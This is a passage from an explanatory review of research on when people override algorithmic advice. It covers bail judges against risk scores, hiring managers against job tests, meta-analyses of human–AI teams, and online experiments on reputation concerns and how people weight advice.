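M(algorithm), the algorithm's misconduct rate, is hard to calculate because misconduct is visible only among people whom a judge released. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 128, or 16%, commit misconduct. The algorithm would also release 800 defendants, including 720 whom the judge released. Of those 720, 94 commit misconduct. Nobody knows what the other 80 would have done, because the judge kept them in jail. If all of them had behaved, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 12%, and if none had, it would be 22%, so the judge could be better or worse than the algorithm. Angelova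 and colleagues made such best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone in jail and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Using the 13.1% rate among the 720 people on both lists would not solve the problem. If the judge has any skill, the 80 people in jail are riskier than the rest of the algorithm's list, so leaving them out makes the algorithm look too good.

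The solution depends on the court's rotation of judges, which assigns people arrested at the same time and place to a judge almost at random. The 80% of defendants with the lowest scores are therefore equally risky, on average, whoever hears their cases. Researchers can use lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released the people they detained.

Suppose that judges who release 90% of this low-scoring group have a 12% misconduct rate among those they release, and judges who release 95% have a rate of 12.5%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13% if everyone in the group went free, as the algorithm would recommend. The judge in the example had a rate of 16%, so Δ is 3 percentage points, or 24 extra people committing misconduct out of 800 released.

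Angelova and colleagues repeat this calculation for a range of score cutoffs. They estimate that the misconduct rate would be 11.5% if the algorithm released 69% of defendants, 13.0% if it released 80%, and 14.7% if it released everyone. They can then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient judges. The line seldom has to extend far, because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The main result hardly changed when the researchers stopped the line at the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants.

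### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.5. After adjusting for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The differences between judges partly persisted, as a judge whose predicted performance from the first half of their cases was one point worse did 0.69 points worse on average in the second half.

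The study also compares judges with a policy of releasing people at random. Random release would give a misconduct rate of 14.7% however many people the court released, because the released group would be an average sample of defendants. Nearly 70% of judges did worse than that. This figure is much less certain than the 90%, as the results of alternative analyses show:

| Analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
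|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved instead of straight lines | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants facing felony charges | 78% | 14% |
| Other defendants | 81% | 80% |

In every version, at least three-quarters of judges did worse than the algorithm. But the share who did worse than chance ranges from 14% to 92%, so the evidence that most judges do is much weaker than the evidence that most would do better by following the algorithm's ranking.

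Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have released everyone and had a lower misconduct rate than the judges' 15.9%. However, more people would have committed misconduct. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 committed misconduct. If all 1,000 had been released, about 147 would have. Whether the increase is worth it depends on the value of keeping another 170 people out of jail.

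### Why the override rate did not identify the good judges

To find out what distinguished the better judges, the researchers split the 62 into a more skilled group of 19 and a less skilled group of 43. The more skilled group is larger than 10% of judges because it includes everyone the data did not clearly show to be worse than the algorithm. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the less skilled group's was 3.5 points above. Some of that gap is due to luck, because the researchers used the same results to form the groups.

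The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar records. A court that ranked its judges by adherence would therefore learn almost nothing about which ones to trust. When the researchers used each judge's exact performance instead of sorting judges into two groups, each extra percentage point in the override rate was associated with 0.2 points more misconduct. But this could be due to chance, and override rates explained only 6% of the variation between judges.

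Years of experience did not predict skill either. A career in the police was the only background characteristic that clearly did, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

### What the better judges knew and used

The judges' private information seems to explain most of the difference. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two imitations performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The more skilled judges did better than their imitation, so they must have benefited from facts or impressions that the model lacked. The less skilled judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they considered made their decisions worse.

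The reports show that less skilled judges were especially reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They also gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as that a defendant posed a threat to a witness, even though these warnings did predict misconduct.

They also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, less skilled judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts. More skilled judges' release rate hardly changed, though the evidence for a difference between the groups is only suggestive. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one for white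 defendants. Misconduct among those released did not noticeably fall, which suggests that the extra caution achieved little.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances when setting bail, and less to race. In court they set money bail less often and more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. These conditions complicate the result, because treatment might prevent misconduct. Some of the better judges may have been good at preventing misconduct as well as predicting it.

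### Other goals a judge might have

A judge who seems to make mistakes may be pursuing a goal that the researchers did not measure. The law in this court rules out most such goals, and Angelova and colleagues tested several others. Judges who cared mainly about violence would look unskilled if most misconduct was missed court dates, but 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only new violent offences. Concern for racial fairness does not explain the result either. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, and they tended to be more accurate than the other judges.

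The study is less able to detect skill at preventing rare but very serious crimes. When the researchers weighted misconduct by its cost to society, they used the lowest available estimate for each type of crime, such as the cost of an assault for any crime against a person. So if a judge was unusually good at spotting potential murderers, the results would reflect little of that skill.

Judges may also worry about blame. Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision. Fear of blame could explain why judges detain people whom the algorithm would release, but it does not easily explain why the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study released more than half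 of those whom the algorithm would detain.

At sentencing, judges are allowed to consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. A judge who departs from a risk score may have predicted the risk accurately but decided that something else mattered more, so the bail result doesn't apply to sentencing.

### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

Overriding the algorithm looks much more sensible in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings from the trial. In a randomly chosen half of them, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without it.

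Decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 76% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by only about 6 percentage points, even though the adherence rate was 76%.

Showing judges the recommendation did not make their decisions more accurate, and following it in every case would have made them worse. The recommendations were too harsh. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges working alone required it in 25%. Many of the additional defendants would have behaved without cash bail.

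The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues test how well an algorithm ranks defendants and let each judge set the release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues test the algorithm's recommendations as given. An algorithm that ranked defendants well but recommended cash bail too often would do well in the first comparison and badly in the second. Judges would then be right to reject many of its recommendations, but they would do even better by following its ranking with a more lenient cutoff.

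The algorithms and courts also differed, so neither result applies everywhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and find mixed results when algorithms are compared with judges. They conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Hiring managers who overruled a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of these workers left within 99 days, although the firms paid for several weeks of training. To reduce turnover, the firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). They encouraged their 445 hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

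The test contained useful information. Locations adopted it at different times, which let the researchers compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

An exception is a pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and passed over the higher-rated one. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. Suppose three green applicants, two yellow and one red compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Two greens remain unhired, so the yellow hire creates two exceptions. The worst possible choice, the red and one yellow, would have created seven, so the exception rate is 2/7, or 29%. Dividing by the maximum keeps managers from looking disobedient just because they had few green applicants. The average rate in the study was 22%.

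A manager might make exceptions because an interview revealed something that the test missed, or because the manager was biased or mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues represent this with a model in which the manager values an applicant at

U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is whatever else appeals to the manager, such as a shared hobby, and k is the weight the manager gives to it. Mistaken beliefs about what makes a good worker also count as part of b. Managers make more exceptions if they know more about a, but also if k is larger. The exception rate alone cannot separate these causes, but the quality of the hires can. If managers made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, those who made more of them should hire better workers.

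With the full set of controls, workers instead stayed in their jobs 6% less time for each standard deviation increase in their manager's exception rate. The test also helped less where managers often overruled it. It increased the time workers stayed by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation higher.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared individual workers, using applicants whom a manager had passed over but the same firm hired in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the reds, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellows, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The managers' private information therefore did not make up for the lower ratings, at least for the red applicants.

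### Limits of the hiring test

The researchers could see who started work but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow applicant would appear to have made an exception. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely.

Managers may also have preferred productive workers to those who would stay longer. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, and there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a large gain in speed that would justify the shorter stays.

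A harder problem is that the study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, and did not randomly forbid some managers to make them. Even if frequent exceptions are harmful, a manager who overrules the test once a year, after an outstanding interview, could do better than one who never does. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit exceptions instead of banning them, much as the vending machine company later did with overrides.

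The managers' exception rates clearly predicted worse results, unlike the judges' override rates. But the relationship is too weak to use for evaluating individual managers. For a worker who would otherwise stay 99 days, a 6% reduction is about six days, and many other things affect how long someone stays.

### Where people and AI do better together

Experiments on many other tasks show a similar pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks, the researchers divided differences in performance by the standard deviation. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

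| People with AI, compared with | Effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, on creating content | +0.19* |
| The better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, but the difference between these and the results from decision tasks was statistically significant.

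AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment the meta-analysis describes, people recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers with 69%. When the task in the same experiment was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

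This is further evidence that people wrongly reject good advice when making decisions. Anyone who had copied every AI answer about the hotel reviews would have scored 73%, so people must have lowered their scores overall by changing answers. The radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight made a similar mistake. On the bird pictures, however, copying every answer would have lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points.

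The meta-analysis also helps explain how a tool can raise productivity while its users ignore advice they should follow. The 15% gain among support agents came from comparing people who had the tool with people who didn't. As the hotel reviews show, people can do much better with an AI than without it and still do worse than if they followed it more often.

### Whether the lesson applies to generative tools

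Most of the AI in these studies calculates a score or picks a category, whereas a language model writes text. But newer experiments suggest that the basic pattern also holds for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have made errors in extracting the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other differences between the experiments.

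It is still easier to tell when someone was wrong to reject a score than when someone was wrong to ignore a draft. When a judge overrides a recommendation to release someone, that person goes to jail. A support agent who ignores a good suggested greeting loses almost nothing, and bail courts have no such harmless rejections.

Bail judges and hiring managers also get unusually little feedback. When a released defendant returns to court after a new arrest, the case generally goes to a different judge, and the hiring managers did not supervise the people they chose. Both could repeat a mistake for years without noticing. Support agents see within minutes whether a reply has solved the customer's problem, and programmers can run the code. They have a much better chance of learning which suggestions to follow. The 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm are therefore a poor basis for estimating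 how many agents ignore suggestions they should follow.

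## Online experiments on why workers reject good advice

Company and court records show which recommendations people rejected, but rarely why. In an online experiment, researchers can vary one possible reason for rejecting advice while keeping the advice the same. They also know the right answer in each case, so they can tell whether rejecting the advice was a mistake.

### When an evaluator can see who relied on AI

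Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people follow AI advice less when doing so might affect their reputation. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork for a half-hour job that paid $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. After the worker chose a category, the screen showed an AI's choice. If the two differed, the worker could switch to the AI's answer. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

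The employer promised to invite 30% of the workers back at double the pay, guided by scores from a human resources specialist. A randomly chosen third learned that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The rest learned that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. Almog told everyone that the specialist would judge how accurate they were likely to be in another session of the same AI-assisted task, so workers who wanted a good score had a strong incentive to follow good recommendations.

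| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, out of all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, out of pictures where the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1%* |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Improvement from first to final answer, in percentage points | 23.8 | 20.3 |

The asterisk marks a difference from the other group that could be due to chance. Making reliance visible reduced switching by 4.3 percentage points, a 14% relative drop, and lowered final accuracy by 2.7 points.

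Workers and the AI agreed from the start on about half the pictures. If those pictures count as cases of following the AI, the adherence rate was about 83% when reliance was hidden and 79% when it was visible, much higher than the rates in the first row.

Workers can follow less advice without becoming less accurate. In the hidden group, about 30 switches per 100 pictures raised the number of correct answers by about 24, so at least 3 of the switches were useless or harmful. Workers who skipped mainly those switches would have lost little or no accuracy.

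To test whether workers in the visible group had become more selective about which advice they followed, Almog took the hidden group's records and replaced a random 14% of the accepted recommendations with the workers' first answers. This lowered the hidden group's reliance to the visible group's level and reduced its improvement from AI from 23.8 to 20.4 points, almost exactly the visible group's 20.3. The workers who knew that the specialist would see their reliance were therefore no better than chance at choosing which advice to reject.

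### What a penalty for relying on AI does to decisions

Almog explains the result with a simple model. Let p be the worker's confidence in their first answer. If only accuracy matters, the worker should switch whenever p is below the AI's accuracy of 85%. If the worker expects the evaluator to treat each switch as equivalent to losing λ correct answers, the worker should switch only when

p < 0.85 − λ

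A second job gave a rough estimate of λ. Almog asked 93 of the rehired workers to score 20 other workers, and paid them more if someone they had ranked highly later answered correctly. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by one point, while each percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. Three extra switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

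Someone who expects that penalty should switch only when they are less than 49% sure of their first answer. So a worker who is 60% sure that a picture shows a bear would keep that answer, even though the AI is right 85% of the time.

This penalty does not fully explain what workers did. With λ at 0.36, no worker should give up a switch that is worth more than 0.36 correct answers. But switching fell by 4.3 points and accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so workers lost about 0.6 correct answers for each switch they gave up. They may have expected a harsher penalty, or they may have rejected advice without weighing the loss in accuracy.

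The evaluators' penalty may have been rational, since a worker who gets 80% right with little help may be more skilled than one who needs a lot of it. But that skill would matter less in the second job, because the AI would be available again.

Workers seem to have worried most about looking unsure of themselves. At the end of the first job, they chose one sentence to emphasise in their public feedback, praising either their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. In the hidden group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of workers who learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. Effort was the most common choice in both groups.

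Half the workers in the visible group also received the reassurance that the specialist knew all the candidates had strong records on Upwork, but they relied on the AI no more than the other half did.

Reputation explains about a third of the lost accuracy. Workers could have been right 85% of the time by copying every recommendation, but even the hidden group reached only 79.1%, a shortfall of 5.9 points. Visibility widened the shortfall to 8.6 points.

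An employer could not solve the problem by rewarding adherence instead. In Almog's model, workers switch to the advice when their confidence in their own answer falls below a cutoff. A bonus for each switch, equal to a tenth of the pay for a correct answer, would raise that cutoff from 85% to 95%. Workers would then over-rely on the advice, since someone 90% sure of an answer would abandon it for advice that is right 85% of the time.

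### Supervisors' trust in employees who use AI

Employees have some reason to worry about how their use of AI looks. Meyers, Bigman and Briker published six studies on this in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. In one experiment, supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging the quality of the work. They trusted 68% of employees who had worked without AI and 24% of those who had used it (Tangermann, 2026, *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*).

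*Use of AI at Work Damages Managers' Trust in Employees*, a Hebrew news report (Blizovsky, 2026), describes five of the studies as games in which participants' decisions to trust someone affected their earnings. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. In the sixth study, academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students.

The two news reports differ on whether company policy can remove the penalty. Tangermann writes that it exists even where employers encourage AI. Blizovsky reports that it persisted where the employer allowed AI but was no longer statistically significant where the employer explicitly encouraged it. Blizovsky's account is more specific and includes a chart from Bigman on the effect of company policy. A smaller penalty might still exist where employers encourage AI, since a nonsignificant result does not show that the effect is zero.

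The experiment with the 68% and 24% figures also cannot show whether the distrust was deserved. If AI users check their reports less carefully, a supervisor who can't inspect the work may be right to trust them less.

These studies also differ from Almog's in what the observer sees. All of Almog's workers used the same AI, so only how often they switched could count against them. In these studies, supervisors reacted to any use of AI, so a support agent who follows one suggestion in ten counts as an AI user just as much as a colleague who follows six. This kind of penalty may stop people from opening a tool at all, without changing how many suggestions they follow once they open it.

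It may also lead workers to hide their use of AI. *The transparency dilemma* reports thirteen experiments on people and organisations that disclosed using AI, including supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds. Disclosure reduced trust in them, and believing that the AI was accurate lessened the effect but did not remove it. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research by Anicich and Brouwers in which mistrust within an organisation discouraged workers from being open about using AI. If an employee reads a suggestion and rewrites it so that nobody will notice, the software may record the suggestion as ignored. A low adherence rate could therefore partly reflect concealed use.

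### Giving every piece of advice the same weight

People can also reject good advice because they misjudge how much their own knowledge adds. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. The participants sometimes had *private information*. They tended to combine the two predictions in the same way every time:

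final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast

The weight w on the algorithm's advice should be low when the person has important information that the algorithm lacks, and high otherwise. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the term "naive advice weighting" for the habit of keeping w constant.

Suppose a shop manager forecasts weekly ice cream sales by always averaging the algorithm's forecast with their own. The algorithm uses past sales, prices and the weather. One week, the manager knows that a festival next door should double sales. In an ordinary week, the manager has no extra information and makes only a rough guess.

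| | Algorithm's forecast | Manager's own forecast | Best forecast | Manager's final forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival week | 100 | 200 | 200 | 150 | 50 too low |
| Ordinary week | 100 | 140 | 100 | 120 | 20 too high |

The manager follows the algorithm too much in the festival week and too little in the ordinary week. The weight of advice is 50% in both weeks, so measuring it alone would not reveal either mistake.

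A campaign for higher adherence could reduce the manager's errors, but it might also lead the company to conclude wrongly that the manager's judgement was worthless. Over nine ordinary weeks and one festival week, the manager's errors add up to 230 units. The total would fall to 165 if the manager moved three-quarters of the way to the algorithm's forecast, and to 100 if the manager copied it every time. A manager who copied the algorithm in ordinary weeks and overrode it for the festival would make no errors.

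Balakrishnan and colleagues found that naive weighting increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced error by 25%. The participants didn't need to know how the algorithm combined those facts. In the example, a manager who learns that the forecast already includes the weather has no reason to raise the forecast again for a sunny week, but can see that it leaves out the festival.

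A third experiment encouraged people not to average at all, but to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information. This reduced error by 34%. The shop manager would start at 100 and add 100 for the festival, or nothing in an ordinary week. The manager's rough guess of 140 would no longer affect the forecast.

An average weight can also combine people who behave very differently. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension investments, the average weight on the AI's advice was 0.41. But 77 participants, nearly a fifth, changed nothing after seeing the advice, while the others moved about halfway towards it. What the AI recommended determined which way people moved but explained little of how completely they followed it. This fits the idea that people habitually give advice a certain weight, but proving it would require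 observing how the same person responds to several different recommendations, so this result isn't proof.

### Recommendations that complement what people know

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the benefit of an AI depends on the information it adds to what the person already has. Even a very accurate algorithm can add almost nothing if people already have the information it provides.

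McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in an online game where participants decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Whether an applicant was good or bad depended on the combination of job and personality type. Participants learned this rule but saw only the job (engineering, sales or communications), while the algorithm had only the personality type. McLaughlin and Spiess randomly varied which algorithm advised each participant.

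Participants made better decisions when the recommendations complemented their own knowledge than when the recommendations were the best decisions the algorithm could make alone. The most successful algorithm was built on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. Participants who used it did better than people without advice and better than any of the algorithms alone.

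An invented example shows how an algorithm that makes worse decisions can give better advice. Of 100 applicants, 60 want sales jobs and 40 want engineering jobs, and half of each group are outgoing and half reserved. All of them would be good hires except the 20 outgoing engineers. The algorithm's only input is whether an applicant is outgoing or reserved. Since 30 of the 50 outgoing applicants and all the reserved ones would be good hires, its best decision is to hire everybody. That decision is right for 80 of the 100 applicants, but the manager learns nothing from it about any particular applicant.

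Now suppose the algorithm instead recommends rejecting all outgoing applicants. The manager knows that all sales applicants are good and ignores the advice for them, but is unsure about the engineers and follows the advice for them.

| Recommendations | Correct if the manager always follows | Adherence rate | Correct decisions by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80 |
| Hire everybody | 80 | 100% | 80 |
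| Hire the reserved, reject the outgoing | 70 | 70% | 100 |

In the last row, the manager ignores 30 recommendations and is right every time. An employer who chose between the two algorithms by either adherence or the accuracy of their recommendations would pick the useless one.

Complementary advice does more harm if people trust it too much. A manager who followed every recommendation in the last row would make only 70 correct decisions. The advice beats "hire everybody" only if the manager overrides more than 10 of the 30 mistaken rejections.

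Such advice is also harder to design. A company usually has records of applicants and how they turned out, but it needs to know what managers would decide alone and when they would follow a recommendation. Managers' behaviour may also change with the algorithm, since they will probably take a rejection more seriously from a system that rejects few people. Unlike Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model of partial adherence, this approach allows for managers who override because they know better.

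McLaughlin and Spiess propose a method for companies that have records only of unassisted decisions. It assumes that people are more likely to follow advice when they would decide badly on their own. That assumption fails for people who are confidently wrong. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people gave AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident.

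A simpler approach is to give advice less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) analysed more than 50,000 predictions about risk. People who received advice only when the system predicted it would help, about a third of the time, were more accurate than people who always received it. Their accuracy was about the same as the algorithm's.

The people who always saw the advice also learned to imitate the algorithm, even in the predictions they made before seeing its answer. Learning from the tool seemed to benefit the support agents, but in a task where people are useful because they notice different things, imitation can make their input redundant.

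### From short online tasks to jobs

Almog's experiment is closer to a real job than the hiring game. The workers were experienced freelancers who believed they were doing paid work for a company, and 135 of the 140 Almog invited back accepted within a week. The effect of visibility stayed about the same across the 50 pictures, so it was not just a brief reaction to the instructions.

Almog thinks the effect is probably larger in ordinary workplaces, where people do more varied work and don't know exactly how their managers will judge them. There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The specialist saw only two numbers about each worker, which made reliance on AI stand out, whereas a manager who has worked with someone for years knows much more about them. Almog's workers also had to commit to an answer first, so switching meant admitting they had changed their mind, but a support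 agent can send a suggested reply without having written a different one.

In some jobs, concern for reputation may even increase adherence. Fear of blame may have had this effect on the bail judges in Albright's study. Following AI can look weak or responsible, depending on who is watching and what happens after a mistake.

Even if the 14% reduction applied to the support agents, it would explain only a small part of their low adherence. Without the worry about reputation, they would follow about 44% of suggestions instead of 38%.

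The experiments also leave out most of the work of checking advice. In Almog's task, workers took about ten seconds to respond to a one-word recommendation that differed from their own answer. A programmer may need an hour to review an agent's changes, so an experiment with blurred pictures can't show how often people reject good advice because checking it takes too long.

The forecasting and hiring experiments both simplified private information by giving participants facts whose value was known. In the hiring game, participants also received the exact rule for using those facts. A real shop manager has to judge whether a rumour about a festival is reliable and estimate how much ice cream visitors will buy. The error of 20% to 61% could be larger or smaller at work, where people have less certain information but more time to learn from their mistakes.

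The overrides by car parts merchants and vending machine workers support the finding that people apply useful knowledge in too many cases. There is less field evidence for complementary recommendations, which are designed around what people tend to miss. Alibaba's packing algorithm comes closest, but it prescribed larger boxes that packers were likely to choose anyway and gave them no new information. A company could test the hiring result by randomly giving some managers the algorithm's best decisions and others complementary advice, then comparing how well the people they hired performed.
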